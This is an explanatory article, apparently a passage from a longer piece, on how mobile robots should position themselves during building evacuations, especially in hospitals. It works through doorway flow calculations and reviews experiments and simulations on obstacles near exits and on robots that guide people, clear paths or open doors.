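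In a hospital, the robot should usually go to a holding room if it can get there before the corridor fills. The robots at Stanford move at about 2 miles per hour (0.9 m/s), so they could cover at most 54 m in the 60 seconds that the earlier alarm rule allows. If the robot can't reach a room in time, it should go to a stretch of wall that the hospital has checked in advance. It should stop in place only when moving would put somebody at risk.

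### The cost of a bad stop

Suppose a 0.91 m cart stops against one side of a double door 1.83 m wide, and 120 people are queuing to get through. If people pass at a rate of 1.3 per second for each metre of free width, the time they need is

time = number of people / (1.3 × free width)

With the door clear, the time is 120/(1.3 × 1.83), or about 50 seconds. With the cart in the doorway, only 0.92 m is free and the time is about 100 seconds. The cart covers just under half of the opening, so it could double the time and still meet California's limit for exit doors.

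The figure of 1.3 reflects how people slow down as they get closer together. In a common fire-engineering formula, people walk at 1.4 × (1 − 0.266*D*) metres per second when there are *D* of them per square metre. The flow is this speed multiplied by *D*, and it peaks at about 1.32 people per second per metre of width when *D* is about 1.9. Engineers usually apply the figure to the width that people use, which leaves out about 0.15 m at each edge of a doorway.

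Healthy adults can leave much faster. Yanagisawa, Kimura and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction of Frictional and Turning Function for Pedestrian Outflow with an Obstacle*, measured 2.80 people per metre per second when fifty women left through a 0.5 m exit. The table shows how these assumptions affect how long 120 people take to leave.

| Assumption | Door clear | Cart in the door |
|---|---|---|
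| 1.3 people per metre per second, full width | 50 s | 100 s |
| 1.3, leaving out 0.15 m at each edge | 60 s | 149 s |
| 2.80, full width | 23 s | 47 s |

The assumed flow rate changes both times but not their ratio, so an operator can see that the cart doubles the time without knowing the exact rate. Subtracting the unused 0.3 m at the edges makes the cart's calculated effect larger, because 0.3 m is a larger share of a narrow gap than of a wide one.

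On the simplest assumption, each second the cart spends in the doorway delays the last person by about half a second. If a porter pulls it out after 30 seconds, the evacuation takes 65 seconds instead of 50. A cart 1.5 m long that drives straight through at 0.8 m/s is in the doorway for about two seconds and delays the last person by only about one second. Leaving the building may be reasonable for a warehouse robot near a wide ground-floor exit, provided it will not freeze in the doorway. A robot on an upper floor can seldom leave, since carts cannot use stairs and elevators may be out of service.

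The formula can exaggerate the cart's effect because it assumes a constant queue. If the 120 people arrive evenly over three minutes, about 0.67 reach the door each second. The gap beside the cart can take 1.2 people per second, so hardly anyone on foot has to wait. The formula also doesn't account for what lies beyond the door. A narrow stairway may already be limiting the flow, in which case a wider door would not help.

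In other cases the formula understates the problem. A cart in the middle of the door leaves the same total width, so the formula still gives 100 seconds, even though many people could not fit through either gap. The formula also covers only pedestrians. A metre-wide bed cannot pass through a 0.92 m gap, so anyone pushing one must wait until somebody moves the cart. Pushing and falls can slow the flow further, and people often take longer to start leaving than to get through the door.

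### Moving patients to the next compartment

Hospitals often cannot take all their patients out of the building quickly, so staff move those in danger through fire-resisting doors into the next compartment on the same floor. Staff take them farther only if the fire spreads.

People with limited mobility may have no other quick way to safety. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2025 fire that killed ten residents of Gabriel House, an assisted living facility in Fall River, Massachusetts. Many of the victims could not get through the narrow hallways after the main elevator failed.

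When patients are moved from one compartment of a building to another, the doors between the compartments must be kept clear first, even if they are far from any exit to the street. An obstacle there should be judged by whether a bed can still get past it rather than by how many people can pass per second, because the cart that doubled the time for 120 pedestrians would stop every bed.

The corridor also has to carry traffic in both directions, because staff go back for the next patient. Two beds, each a metre wide, can pass each other in a corridor 2.44 m wide. A cart flush against the wall leaves 1.53 m, enough for one bed with about half a metre to spare. A robot that pulls over to the wall can therefore still prevent beds from passing each other.

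Its position along the wall matters too. A bed 2.2 m long comes out of a patient's room lengthways and needs most of the corridor's width to turn, so it may not get out if a cart stands opposite the door. A hospital should check the turning space outside each room before approving a stretch of wall for parking.

The compartment that receives the patients also needs free floor space. Five carts, each 0.91 m by 1.5 m, cover about as much floor as three beds, so robots in that compartment have to clear the corridor even though the fire is elsewhere. Robots in the compartment on fire should go to a holding room in their own compartment instead of following the patients through the doors.

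The street exits still matter because visitors leave by them and patients may need them later. But an operator who keeps only these exits clear could leave a robot in the doorway that patients need first.

### Whether an obstacle near an exit can help

Some researchers have found that an obstacle just in front of an exit can speed up an evacuation. An operator might use this finding to defend a robot that stopped there.

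The best-known evidence that an obstacle near an exit can help people leave faster comes from an experiment by Yanagisawa and colleagues, in which fifty women in their thirties and forties left a television studio through an exit 0.5 m wide. The way was clear in six runs, and in six others a column 20 cm in diameter stood in front of the exit, to one side of its centre. The column raised the outflow from 2.80 to 2.92 people per metre per second, a statistically significant increase of about 4%.

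The researchers explain the increase by conflicts between people who try to step into the doorway at the same moment. Suppose *k* people try, and each refuses to give way with probability *ζ*. If two or more refuse, nobody moves. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − *ζ*)^*k* − *kζ*(1 − *ζ*)^(*k* − 1)

With *ζ* = 0.22, the value that best fitted their results, the probability is 21% for four people and 12% for three. They estimated that about four people normally compete for an exit this narrow, and that the column reduced that number to about three.

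The position of the column is critical. People also slow down when they turn, and a column in the centre forces those walking straight ahead to go round it. The researchers' model predicts an outflow of 2.78 for a central column, slightly lower than with no column, but they did not test this position.

The benefit was also small, saving about 1.5 seconds in an evacuation of fifty people. When the women left in single file without a column, the outflow was 3.23, 15% higher than in the ordinary evacuation, so an orderly queue helped much more than the column did. The exit was narrower than the 0.71 m that US workplace rules require for exit access, and the column was much smaller than a delivery robot.

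In *Redefining the role of obstacles in pedestrian evacuation*, Garcimartín, Maza and colleagues (2018) found no such benefit in a larger set of experiments. They ran 90 evacuation drills with two groups of students and one group of soldiers, through doors 69 or 75 cm wide. In 47 of the drills, a cylinder a metre across stood directly in front of the door.

| Group | People per drill | Distance from obstacle to door | Effect on evacuation time |
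|---|---|---|---|
| First group of students | About 90 | 1.0 m | None noticeable |
| Second group of students | 72 | 0.7 m | None noticeable |
| Soldiers | About 165–180 | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 m | None noticeable |

The groups got out clearly faster when the researchers told them to avoid deliberate contact than when the researchers allowed them to push moderately, with or without the obstacle.

When the soldiers pushed, the crowd sometimes surged sideways, and the obstacle greatly reduced these surges. Surges can knock people over, so an obstacle might prevent some injuries even if it saves no time. However, the researchers did not measure falls, and they call for further tests with other shapes, positions and levels of pushing. They do not rule out that some arrangement would shorten the evacuation.

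Two details of these drills count against using a robot this way. Students in the first group pushed a 300 kg obstacle back by as much as 10 cm, so a crowd could easily shift a light robot out of position. The one-ton water tank used in the later drills left a gap of only about 0.57 to 0.76 m between its side and the edge of the doorway. A wheelchair user would probably not have got through, even if the door had been wider.

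A moving robot has a different effect. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018) asked 11 people to walk towards an exit door through an area 10 m long and 4 m wide. People walked either normally or fast, with either no robot or a small robot driving from side to side across their path at a top speed of 0.2 or 0.8 m/s. The researchers ran each of these six conditions three times.

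People walked more slowly when the robot was there, and even more slowly when it moved faster. The effect was strongest near the robot and greater for people walking fast. The group was small, and the results may have depended on where the robot was when people reached it, as well as on its speed. The researchers reported walking speeds but not how many people got through the door per second, and they did not test panic.

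They suggest that slowing a crowd can help because a crowd that rushes an exit may get out more slowly. Garcimartín and colleagues found that pushing did delay people, which supports part of this argument. But the 11 walkers in the corridor experiment were not in a crush at the door, so slowing them gained nothing. To be useful, a robot would have to slow a crowd early enough to prevent pushing, without adding more delay than it saved. The corridor experiment does not show that a robot can do this.

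*Effect of A Moving Obstacle on Pedestrian Evacuation Simulation* (Xu, Song and Zhang, 2021) reports a more favourable result. 200 simulated pedestrians left a room while a robot 0.6 m across moved from side to side at 0.5 m/s, one metre in front of the exit. The average evacuation time fell, and nobody took more than 100 seconds any more. People coming along the walls got out sooner, but those straight in front of the door took longer.

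The simulation used a standard crowd model in which people and obstacles repel one another. Garcimartín and colleagues point out that most existing models predict a benefit from obstacles, which their own drills did not show. The simulated robot never stalled, and all the simulated people could walk around it. The result justifies running an experiment, but not putting a robot in front of a real exit.

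An operator could justify keeping a robot near an exit only after testing the same model in the same position, including with wheelchairs and beds, and getting the fire authority's agreement. Even then, a fixed column would be more reliable, because it cannot drift or run out of power. An operator could not justify leaving a robot there just because it happened to stop there. The experiments give no reason to allow a robot in the doorway itself, where it narrows the opening.

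### Robots that lead people out

Some robots are meant to help people evacuate. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with a robot. The robot then offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. The study had 112 subjects, some alone and some in groups, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot. This percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so it probably leaves out six subjects.

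In a comparison of two designs for evacuation robots, people waited equally long before leaving, but the evacuation took less time when several robots were involved.

The result shows that most people will follow a robot when they believe there may be a fire. This could help if the nearest exit is blocked, but it also makes the robot's mistakes more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues prefer robots that simply keep out of the way, both for legal reasons and because people might follow a malfunctioning robot into danger. A hospital that uses guiding robots would need to give them reliable information about which exits are open.

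A guiding robot moves in the same direction as the people behind it, so it obstructs them mainly if it is too slow or stops at the exit. At 0.9 m/s, it takes about 56 seconds to cover 50 m. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s would need about 38 seconds, so the robot would delay them by about 17 seconds in a corridor too narrow for overtaking. It should go straight through the exit and well beyond it, or turn aside before reaching it.

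Petersen, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman compared two strategies for people who do not leave at once. One robot nudged them towards the exit, while the other stayed nearby and waited for instructions. In a test with 20 participants, the nudging robot did better. The test took place in a simulated environment, so it does not show how either robot would affect other people trying to get past. The waiting robot seems more likely to get in the way, because it stays near people who may be standing in a corridor.

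### Robots that clear the way

A robot might also push aside furniture that blocks a shorter route. Nayyar and Wagner tested this in *Aiding Emergency Evacuations Using Obstacle-Aware Path Clearing*, but only in simulations of an office, a hospital and a school. The robot had a floor plan and a list of objects it could move. When one of these objects was on its planned route, the robot pushed it with its front bumper.

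When the robot succeeded, average evacuation times fell because people could take the shorter route. But while it was pushing the object, the robot itself stood in that route. Sometimes it moved the object just far enough to open a gap briefly. The simulated evacuees then turned back from the long route, found the robot in their way and had to turn round again, so they lost time before they could save any.

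The hospital was the hardest place, because its corridors were narrow. The robot failed to clear the path in two of five runs with a coarse map and in four of five with a fine one. Objects caught on other furniture, and the robot sometimes got stuck pushing against something it could not move. The simulation gave the robot its own exact position and that of every object it detected, which made the task easier than it would be in a real building.

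The researchers propose better object detection, a better check of whether the path is open, and letting the robot pull objects as well as push them. An operator would also have to limit where and how long the robot works to keep it from blocking the way itself. The operator could let it push only when people have another open route, have it direct them to that route until it finishes, and make it back out after a set time if the object has not moved. The simulated robot had no such time limit.

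Snowdy and colleagues' robot opens doors ahead of evacuees. It finds the button of an automatic door with its camera, presses it with its arm and drives through. It can also fetch a flashlight or a bottle of water for rescuers. If a person enters a set area near the door, the robot stops what it is doing and retreats to a safe position. The software begins this response in less than 0.2 seconds.

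The researchers ran 75 trials on a real robot and 30 in simulation, and 97 of the 105 succeeded.

| Task | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door and go through | 15 real | 15 |
| Make way for a person in the doorway | 15 real | 14 |
| Go through a door that a person holds open | 15 real | 13 |
| Fetch an object, then go through | 30 real | 26 |
| Go through two doors, fetch an object and return | 10 simulated | 10 |
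| Make way for a simulated person | 10 simulated | 10 |
| Go round an obstacle, then through a held door | 10 simulated | 9 |

In the one failure to make way, a fast-moving person had left the area before the robot finished retreating, and the robot briefly started towards the door again. In an evacuation, somebody else would probably be arriving at that moment. In the two failures with a held door, the door was only partly open, so the robot treated it as closed and tried to press the button. In the simulated failure, an obstacle had made the approach so narrow that the robot's safety margin covered the doorway, and the robot froze because it could not find a path.

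None of the trials was a real evacuation or included a crowd. To stay out of the way, this robot retreats whenever someone comes near the door, so if people arrive in a steady stream, it may never reach the button to help them.

Another drawback is that the robot itself drives through the door. The door stays open for about 10 seconds. At 0.4 m/s, the robot takes five seconds, about half that time, to go from a metre in front of the door to a metre beyond it. The robot would be more useful if it stayed beside the button, outside the path to the door, and pressed the button again whenever the door began to close. If the robot would narrow the route by standing there, it would be better for a member of staff to hold the door.
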